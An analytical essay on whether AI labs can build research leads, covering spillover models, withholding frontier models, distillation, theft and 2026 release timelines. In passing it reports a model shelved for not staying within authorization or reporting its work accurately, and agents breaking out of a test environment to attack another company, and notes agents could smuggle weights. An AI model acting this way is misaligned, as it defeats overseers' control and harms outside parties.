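Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute might make up the difference. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A smaller lab can copy ideas, but a new method that benefits both sides equally doesn't offset a tenfold gap in compute. Larger labs also read smaller labs' papers and hire their researchers. Epoch AI adds that a lab with more compute can run more copies of its best AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even at a constant compute ratio.

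Extra staff or exclusive use of a better model can also lengthen the time lead, while spillovers shorten it. A spillover is knowledge or capability that another lab gains without paying the first lab its full value, for example when a researcher changes jobs or a rival works out a method from a published result. Repeating a discovery can also be easier than making it the first time, because the follower already knows the problem has a solution.

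A simple equation can combine these effects. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's, so that *x* is 0 when they are level. Then

d*x*/d*t* = (leader's growth rate − follower's growth rate) − *s* × *x*

The growth rates cover each lab's own research, and *s* is the rate at which spillovers close the gap. If the leader's research is faster by a constant amount, the gap widens until spillovers exactly offset the difference. It then stays at

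*x* = (leader's growth rate − follower's growth rate) / *s*

Suppose the leader has exclusive use of a model 4.7 ECI points better than the follower's best, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. If each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, the rough average for Anthropic's recent models, the leader has 1.5 times the follower's research effort. If progress is proportional to effort and the follower's own work triples its efficiency every year, the leader's efficiency grows 5.2-fold a year. Without spillovers, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

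Now let *s* be 2 a year, so that spillovers alone would halve the logarithmic gap in about four months. Although the leader does 50% more research than the follower every year, its efficiency levels off at about 1.3 times the follower's, and its time lead levels off at two months.

Nobody has measured *s* for AI labs, and the 9 per cent figure is probably too high. At 3 per cent per point, the estimate adjusted for experimental compute, the gap would grow about 1.2-fold a year without spillovers and settle at about 1.1-fold with them. The illustration also assumes that the labs have equal staff and chips, that knowledge passes only from leader to follower, and that the model advantage never changes. A 1.3-fold lead in efficiency is equivalent to less than 2 ECI points, so the leader would need something else, such as a larger training run, to keep its model 4.7 points ahead.

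The most important factor left out is that ideas get harder to find at the frontier, which favours the follower. If the leader's 4.7 points came entirely from better algorithms, its algorithms would be about twice as efficient as the follower's. If the returns to research effort are 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and doubling the effort doubles progress, the leader would then need about twice as much effort as the follower for its next 1 per cent improvement. With only 1.5 times the effort, it would improve about three-quarters as fast, and the gap would close even without spillovers. If the better model came from a bigger training run instead, both labs would have equally good algorithms and the leader would keep its full advantage.

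In general, a lab's growth rate rises with its efficiency only if the lab meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Between two labs with the same staff and compute, the leader is more efficient, so it grows faster only if that condition holds. A loop too weak to sustain itself therefore cannot widen the leader's algorithmic lead, even if it speeds up both labs a great deal.

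With spillovers, the loop has to be stronger still to widen a lead. Chan and colleagues use estimates for fully automated research that imply a lab with 1 per cent higher efficiency increases its efficiency about 0.4 per cent faster. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the loop alone would widen the logarithmic gap between labs at about 70 per cent a year. Spillovers with an *s* of 2 would more than cancel that until progress was nearly three times as fast. The gap would then widen unless spillovers had sped up too.

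### Do spillovers speed up with research?

Suppose both labs in the illustration start working ten times as fast while *s* stays at 2. They still settle at a time lead of two months, but the leader's efficiency is now about 16 times the follower's instead of 1.3 times. If spillovers also become ten times as fast, the efficiency ratio stays at 1.3 and the time lead falls to about six days. We cannot tell which of these will happen from estimates of how much AI will speed up each lab.

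Some spillovers would probably not speed up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI systems doing research, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave a frontier lab and start a competitor. If AI systems do most of the research and fewer people understand it, rivals also have less to gain by hiring the lab's staff.

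Copying a method takes time as well. Epoch AI notes that even if a smaller lab knew exactly how to reproduce a rival's new model on the day of its release, it would still need a new training run of perhaps three months. At ten times today's pace, the rival's efficiency would grow about 16-fold in that time. The smaller lab would fall less far behind if it could add the method to a model it had already trained.

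But AI could also make copying faster. A follower could use its own AI researchers to test many possible explanations for a rival's result. AI could also help with theft. Stealing the leader's model would remove most of the time lead at once, while a follower that stole only a description of a training method would still have to put it into practice. If it becomes easier to steal a lab's secrets than to protect them, the time lead could shrink just as progress speeds up.

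### What formal models of the race add

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a more complex version of this model, in which a leading country and a following one develop advanced AI. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month, equivalent to an *s* of about 1.3 a year. If each side's own research goes at a steady speed, the gap settles at the difference between the two speeds divided by the diffusion rate, as in the equation above.

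Gan also asks how long the leader could stop before the follower caught up. In his main scenario, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide but slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the rest mostly through its own research, which is slow. Catch-up time is therefore a third measure of a lead, and it can be much longer than the time lead.

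Catch-up time can also fall while the capability gap stays the same. Imagine that both countries stop developing their models but keep buying chips. If only the follower then resumed work, it would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two. A fixed amount of research takes less time with more compute, which is also why a time lead shrinks between labs with equal resources. In one variant, the follower starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months if the leader stops.

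The size of the diffusion effect is derived from assumptions rather than measured. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and calculated that diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress for the two numbers to be consistent. This share is sensitive to the assumed lag. In a simpler calculation with the same catch-up time, it would be 94 per cent for a follower four months behind and 58 per cent for one eight months behind.

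The follower in this scenario depends so heavily on the leader that it can hardly ever overtake. At equal capability, the follower's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. The leader could cut research from 50 per cent of its compute to 0.85 per cent and still narrowly finish first. This result has little bearing on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all do a lot of their own research. It is more relevant to a lab that mainly copies. Such a lab can draw level by learning from a leader, but diffusion stops once the labs are level, so it needs faster research of its own to get ahead.

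Gan's scenario also shows how a constant time lead can turn into a large capability gap. He measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At full speed, the leader finishes in 18 months and covers the second half of the scale in the last three. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 0.06 at the start and by 0.71 when the leader finished.

In Burtsev's model, improvements pass between labs in both directions, whereas in Gan's they pass only from the leader to the follower. Burtsev tracks how much further improvement each gain produces, both at the lab that made it and at the others. Suppose a 1 per cent gain at one lab later brings a further 0.7 per cent gain at the same lab and 0.4 per cent at its only rival, and the same is true of the rival's gains. On its own, each lab's gains would shrink with every round, because 0.7 is below 1. Together, the two labs get a total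 of 1.1 per cent from each 1 per cent, so their combined progress accelerates.

Meanwhile, the gap between the two labs shrinks. After one round, the first lab has gained 0.7 per cent and the second 0.4, so the difference has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.3. The exchange that makes the industry accelerate therefore also keeps the labs close together. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration in AI research as a whole would not show that any one lab was pulling away.

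Burtsev simulates the two extremes with three labs in each. When the labs exchange little, their capabilities drift apart gradually, and the first lab to reach superintelligence takes 6.1 years to get there from AGI. When they exchange a lot, the first lab takes 2.8 years, even though Burtsev sets the labs' research effort 20 per cent lower. He chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, so the years are not forecasts.

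Gan models a race between three labs and reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. In his calibration, racing labs take 18 months to reach the final milestone, and labs that publish everything take 69. The results differ because Burtsev fixes the labs' effort in advance, while Gan lets them choose it. Gan's labs also fear a catastrophe that would destroy the value of winning for all of them, so they slow down when speed no longer brings an advantage. In both models, free exchange removes the gap between labs. Gan notes that real labs keep some research private and publish the rest late, so they would fall well short of full, immediate publication.

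In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma considers ways for a leader to pull away that do not require AI to improve itself. The paper models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Each gap can widen the others, so all three may grow even if each would close by itself.

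Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found two broad outcomes. In one, the spread of technology or slow investment erodes the early lead. In the other, even a modest lead grows until the follower cannot recover. An intelligence explosion is enough to cause the second outcome, but it can also occur without one. Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that companies can deploy it reliably, so the model fits an economy after AGI better than it fits labs in 2026. The simulations still point to an advantage that a lab gives up by using its best model only for research, since the loops from wider use and higher income both need customers.

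Some economists' models of patent races allow leapfrogging, in which a follower skips a stage and overtakes the leader. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a version for AI. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The rival would have paid for only one generation of research and could end up ahead.

However, OpenAI would have had GPT-8 first, so with equal resources and skill it would also finish GPT-9 first. Access to GPT-8 could bring the rival almost level, but it would need some other advantage to overtake OpenAI. That advantage might be a larger training run for GPT-9, funded with the money it saved by not developing GPT-7 and GPT-8. In replies to Whitfill, people also objected that OpenAI could use its best model only internally and sell a weaker or narrower one, so the rival would have to build its own GPT-8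 or steal OpenAI's.

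## What a lab gains and loses by withholding its best model

If OpenAI kept GPT-8 to itself, as people suggested in reply to Whitfill, a rival could not use it to build GPT-9. But OpenAI would lose money and feedback from customers. Whether withholding helps a lab pull away depends on how far ahead its model is, how long the lab holds it back, and what rivals can buy elsewhere.

### What rivals lose

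A rival that cannot buy the best model has to do its research with the next best, which may be its own or one that a third lab sells. Google's claims about Gemini 4 Argon give some idea of what access is worth. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), an article based on the company's announcement, reports that engineers using Argon submitted over 35 per cent more code through agents and reversed nearly a third fewer changes. They also used it to make one of Google's small open models run 2.85 times as fast. These figures don't show how much sooner Google will have a better model.

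A rival's disadvantage depends on the gap between the withheld model and the best model the rival can get. If that gap is two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and each point adds 3 to 9 per cent to research effort, the range estimated earlier for Anthropic, the withholding lab gains 6 to 19 per cent in research effort over the rival. The lab loses this advantage as soon as another lab sells an equally good model. Withholding therefore works only if the lab is well ahead of every lab that sells its models, or if the other leading labs withhold too.

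Withholding a model also prevents rivals from training on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for labs with little compute to keep up. It notes that the leading labs could make distillation hard by reserving their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

A lab that serves fewer customers can also use the freed chips for experiments and research agents. If it had split its chips evenly between customers and research, moving them all to research would double its research compute. With the same staff, and with weights of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour (σ = 1), its research effort would rise by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

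Complete secrecy would also keep competitors from learning what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because seeing one lab succeed persuades others that the effort is worthwhile. Secrecy may also protect a model from thieves who don't know it exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls this "some degree of security through obscurity", but warns that anyone who gets past a lab's security can steal an unreleased model.

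### Customers pay for the next model

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop that runs through the economy. Better AI raises output, higher output pays for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. They note that output can mean a single AI company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at that scale.

For one lab, let *y* be the proportion by which an extra ECI point raises revenue. The lab spends its revenue on chips for training, which improve the next model directly, and on chips for research, which lead to better algorithms. If we leave out data and let *k* be compute's share of research effort, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

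(*r* × *m* × *c*) + (*y* × *c*) + (*r* × *k* × *y* × *c*) > 1

The first term is the research loop from earlier, the second is the loop through training compute, and the third is the loop through research compute. If better models bring in no extra revenue, *y* is zero and only the first term remains.

This example uses the earlier values of 1 for *r* and 6.5 for *c*, with *k* at two-thirds. If each ECI point adds 3 per cent to research effort, the research loop contributes about 0.2. If each point also raises revenue by 3 per cent, the two revenue loops together contribute about 0.33, so revenue from customers contributes more to the lab's acceleration than its research agents do. If each point raises revenue by 8 per cent instead, the three loops total just above 1, and selling its models could let a lab sustain acceleration that it could not sustain through research alone.

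An 8 per cent gain per point is a lot to expect, because at 15 points a year better models alone would more than triple revenue annually. Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers still need to estimate how output responds to capability. The calculation also assumes that a lab buys chips in proportion to its revenue, although new data centres take time to build. But it shows why a lab that uses its best model only for research may accelerate less than one that also sells it.

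A lab that turns customers away gains research compute, but it may not stay ahead for long. Suppose two labs have the same number of chips and each uses half of them for customers. One stops selling, which doubles its research compute, but it can no longer afford new chips. The other keeps selling and increases its chips 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's stock. After seven months, the selling lab has matched the other's research compute, and after a year it has 1.65 times as much. This supports Hoffman's argument that a project that stops trading with the outside market falls behind.

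A leading lab is unlikely to stop selling models altogether. It could withhold only its newest model and keep selling older ones, which would bring in nearly as much money as long as no rival had anything better. It could also pay for chips with investors' money. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that AI companies were not yet profitable, mainly because of their research costs, so they needed investors even while selling their best models.

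Investors have to believe that a withheld model exists and will eventually earn money. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's listing. A lab that is raising money could reassure investors by publishing a withheld model's results, but rivals would then learn what the model can do.

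While a lab withholds its best model, a rival may release a better one than the lab has on sale and take its customers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and had no successor to GPT-6 Astra on sale until 17 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had by then beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, at a lower price. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, ahead of Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65. No outsider has compared GPT-6.1 Astra with these models, so it is unclear whether releasing it would have kept OpenAI ahead.

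### Learning without users

Users also show a lab where its model fails. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that a lab cut off from the outside world would improve mainly at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

Reed starts by observing that AI models get good at what they can practise. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code online, so models have many examples of the work itself. For most other jobs, such as closing a round of investment, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of someone doing the work. Without such examples, a training method that lets a model learn ten times as much from each one doesn't help.

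He also doubts that simulations could supply them. AI researchers inside a data centre could not tell whether success in a simulated restaurant would mean success in a real one. Some of the information does not exist until a product goes on the market, because customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products.

Even in programming, automated tests can mislead. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automated grading. A lab could therefore raise its score without producing more usable code. The problem should be worse in fields where success is harder to define. But Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

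One objection is that a sealed-off lab could build an AI that learns quickly on the job, then release it to learn everything else. Reed replies that the lab would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best. This reply is less convincing, because the lab could compare methods by leaving some existing games, languages and software out of training and measuring how fast the AI learns them.

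The best reply is that the feedback loop, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, requires AI to improve only at AI research. A lab is its own customer for that work, so its researchers can see whether an agent's code runs and whether the resulting model is better without selling anything. In a footnote, Reed grants that coding is an exception to his argument because Anthropic benefits from being its own customer, and he extends the exception to some legal, marketing and communications work.

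Recent results in mathematics support this reply. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematics library said they had formally verified the proof. A lab can improve at such work without customers because a program can check the answer, but this does not show that a sealed-off lab could learn to run a company.

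Research judgement falls somewhere between proving theorems and running a company, because a lab may not know for months whether it chose a good project. But its researchers make such choices every day, and the lab can learn more from their results than from most customers' data. A lab that withholds only its best model also keeps learning from users of its older ones. Reed's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a sealed-off lab would soon be superhuman at everything than against the claim that it could build a lead in AI research.

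### Secrecy, delay and partial release

Labs can withhold a model to different degrees. Under full secrecy, rivals cannot use the model, train on its outputs or learn what it can do, but full secrecy is hard to maintain in a company with thousands of employees. In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

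Delaying a release keeps the model from rivals for a limited time. A lab that delays every model by the same period always uses a better model internally than the one it sells. The table shows the size of this advantage at the recent pace of 15 ECI points a year, assuming rivals have nothing better than the model on sale.

| Delay | Lead over the model on sale | Extra research effort at 3% per point | At 9% per point |
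|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6 points | 2% | 5% |
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 12% | 38% |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 25% | 91% |

Withholding a model for a few weeks therefore gains a lab little, but withholding it for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could matter a good deal. The figures are upper limits for a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because each also has unreleased models of its own.

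A lab that releases a model only to selected customers can still earn some money and learn about the model's faults. Rivals learn roughly what the model can do but cannot use it, as long as no customer passes on access. Google first offered Argon through the Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that the programme vets organisations, limits access to approved teams, and forbids them to share or resell that access.

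Releasing a weakened version denies rivals only the abilities the lab removes. OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse more high-risk requests after finding that people could more easily get around its safeguards, but a rival's engineers can still ask it to write training code. To protect a research lead, OpenAI would have to make the public version worse at AI research.

A lab that sells only a smaller model may not be withholding much. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a fifth as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to existing software, and Mynavi News reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra. The two models could still differ more on open-ended research.

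A lab can also sell its best model while trying to stop rivals from distilling it, which means training their own models on its outputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had strengthened protections against unauthorised distillation. If these protections work, rivals can still use the model as a research tool but will find it harder to distil.

### What the labs did in 2026

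Labs rarely announce when their staff start using a model, so the second column below gives a date by which the lab was already using or testing it. The true head start may be longer. The table covers releases up to late November 2026.

| Model | In use or testing inside the lab by | Selected outsiders | General or paid release | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | None | Risk of cyberattacks |
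| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | Risk of cyberattacks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Further testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | None | None | Did not reliably stay within its instructions |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | October 2026 | None | None | Safety, according to employees |
| Research version of Claude | November 2026 | None | None | Safety, according to employees |
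| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Before 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Not held back after early testing |

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company asked them how much it raised their output. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. It did not release the model to the public because attackers could have used it to exploit the same flaws.

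OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a section on internal deployment, so the company's staff had the model by then. OpenAI released the model to selected organisations first and to paying customers soon afterwards, with limits on its use for hacking.

Google kept Argon from most customers for 13 days. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* attributes the restricted launch to continued testing. By the wider release, Google's Chrome team had used Argon to reorganise code in weeks when the work would otherwise have taken months, so its engineers had probably started that work in September. Google then charged half price for Argon until the end of November. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company was trying to regain ground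 after months of delays.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The company continued to use the base model (the version from before the later stages of training) for further training, so it could build on the work behind Astra without selling it. It sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Safety problems also slowed OpenAI's own work, because it paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

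In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced with an unreleased model. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both labs showed what their models could do while keeping the models from rivals. Mills describes employees' doubts about whether such models are safe to release, but her sources were speaking of unreleased models in general, and the companies may be withholding these two for other reasons.

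Some people outside OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. Mynavi News reports that, according to OpenAI, these early users found that its code was tidier and needed fewer corrections.

### Has any lab withheld a model to gain a research lead?

No lab has publicly given a research lead as its reason for withholding any of these models. That is weak evidence about motives, because a lab that wanted to use a model to pull ahead would have good reason not to say so, as Stix and colleagues argued. Safety could also be both a genuine reason and a convenient one, as it was for the fictional lab OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

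The models that labs have sold are better evidence. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale, and Mowshowitz quotes its statement that this was the first such model it had deployed externally. If OpenAI were mainly trying to keep research tools from its rivals, it should have withheld this model. Instead, it offered the model to businesses and developers for 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have a better model in-house, but it gave up exclusive use of this one.

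The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety and release models too soon. They did not complain that their companies hoarded models to get ahead. This suggests that commercial pressure in late 2026 pushed the labs mainly towards release, as one would expect from the revenue loop.

That could change if the labs decide their best models are too dangerous to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Mills describes a compromise in which outsiders would get access through products for business, science and mathematics. Exame notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and OpenAI released another version of GPT-6.2 Sol on 23 November.

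Keeping models internal would keep them from rivals whatever the lab's motive. The effect on the lab's research would depend on how freely its own staff could use them. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab that took this seriously would also limit its own use of a dangerous model, and so would gain less from withholding it. Outsiders could learn more about a lab's motives from how much of its research it does with withheld models than from its stated reasons for withholding them.

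## How rivals catch up

A lab that keeps its best model to itself stops rivals from using the model or training on its answers. Rivals can still make the same discoveries, read other labs' papers, hire the leader's staff, copy results they have heard about, or steal from it. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether such methods could make up for having a tenth as much compute. That is roughly the position of many Chinese labs and of companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

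### Making the same discovery

Labs work on similar problems with similar tools, so one may discover what another is keeping secret. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests both companies' models, counts the two among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. The jumps may not have been equally large, but OpenAI did not need access to Mythos Preview to make its own.

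Independent discovery is also the only method on Epoch AI's list that could let a lab with little compute overtake the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes such a lab to look for efficient methods, and it can risk trying untested ones because its training runs are smaller, so it loses less when one fails. DeepSeek has developed a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute.

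Epoch AI still expects labs with more compute to innovate at least as fast as those with less. They can run more experiments, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. They also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the ratio is still about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, the formulas that predict how performance improves with scale, and the first reasoning models.

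### Papers and people

A lab can sell a model while keeping its training method secret, or publish the method and never release the model. If the leading lab stops publishing, its rivals learn less from it but can still read everyone else's papers. The leader can read those papers too, and can test the ideas on more chips.

Labs also lose knowledge when researchers leave for rivals, and this is harder to prevent. These researchers know which methods worked and which wasted months, and that knowledge is more useful to a rival if the lab has published nothing. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the much smaller Mistral AI, for example. But Epoch AI points out that others, especially from universities, move to the labs with the most compute, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

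Economists consider this kind of spillover important in other industries. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could offset a tenfold gap in compute. The comparison is loose, as Epoch AI admits, because a company's market value does not show how quickly its engineers can learn a particular method.

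### Copying a result without the recipe

Sometimes a rival needs to know little more than that something can be done. Outsiders at first had only an outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics built their own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90, and Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

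Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks. If that is true, Anthropic was probably already working on something similar. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the full delay would have been longer than two weeks.

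Rivals can still copy a lab in this way when it keeps a model internal, as long as the lab tells people what the model can do. When OpenAI published mathematics from an unreleased model in October 2026, its rivals learned that such results were possible. But they could not query the model or study how its answers changed with the prompt, so they had fewer clues to the method.

A lab that copies others also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs that could borrow a lot from the leaders, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that they still have to do their own research despite borrowing.

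### Distillation

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, gives a follower worked examples it could not have produced itself. The follower does not need to know how the leader trained the model.

DeepSeek tried this with its own R1, using it to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training took about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table compares R1 with three of the models it was used to train, on tests of mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The parameter counts include only the weights a model uses for each token.

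| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Mathematical ability transferred to a small model much better than scientific ability did. Epoch AI also finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, a science benchmark, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A lab that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than a lab that wants a model as broadly capable as the original.

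The evidence on broad capability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its developers' method. OpenAI distilled GPT-5 mini from the larger GPT-5. The mini model is probably several times cheaper to run, and people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini does worse on some other tests, particularly those that depend on recalling facts. From cases like these, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a lab several times more efficient. It calls this the most compelling explanation of how labs with little compute could keep up.

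Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which comes to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. The data would also be cheap, costing $5 million at GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 price of $50 per million output tokens.

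Some outsiders look for distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. One comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Distillation has limits even when the leader sells its best model. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad abilities, and distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other work. A model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks, so a follower still has to build practice environments and pay for reinforcement learning.

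Withholding a lab's best model hinders distillation more than any other way of catching up, although rivals can still distil the models the lab sells. If the lab releases every model six months late, rivals always learn from a model that is at least six months old.

A lab can also try to block distillation while selling the model. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Fable 5 that send suspicious requests, including those that look like distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the switch affects fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw it in about 8 per cent of tasks, mainly science questions. Neither figure measures how many distillation attempts the safeguards catch.

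### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, without paying for the research or the training run. Selling access to a model does not give customers its weights, so a lab has to guard the weights whether or not it releases the model. Withholding the model may help a little, because a model with a few thousand internal users can run in fewer places than one with millions of customers.

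A rival that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and doesn't learn from them how to build the next model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, but DeepCent still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. A stolen training method takes longer to help the rival but is more useful in the long run. Methods may also be easier to steal than weights, because a description of one can fit in a short document or someone's memory.

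IFP, an American think tank, wants government agencies to agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights and to test the guidelines in a government facility, which implies that no agreed standard exists yet. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require labs to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. This would help keep weights and research results from leaking, and could also stop a lab's own agents from smuggling them out. That risk became easier to imagine after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

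### Can efficiency make up for compute?

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It expects distillation to shrink a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several, but not eliminate it, and it doubts that copying methods helps poorer labs much more than richer ones. It does not rule out a breakthrough that changes this, and it calls its evidence pretty limited.

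Estimates of training compute for individual models suggest a gain of about the size Epoch AI describes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against GPT-5's 150, using about an eleventh as much training compute. The slightly lower score explains a factor of about 1.3, and ordinary algorithmic progress of threefold a year explains about 1.7, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Moonshot is one of the labs that Anthropic accused, so some of the remaining factor may come from distillation, and some may come from good engineering or from tuning the model to benchmarks. The estimate for GPT-5's compute is speculative, so five is a rough figure.

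A large supply of chips does not guarantee a lead. Elon Musk's company xAI may have used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored about 2.5 points lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later.

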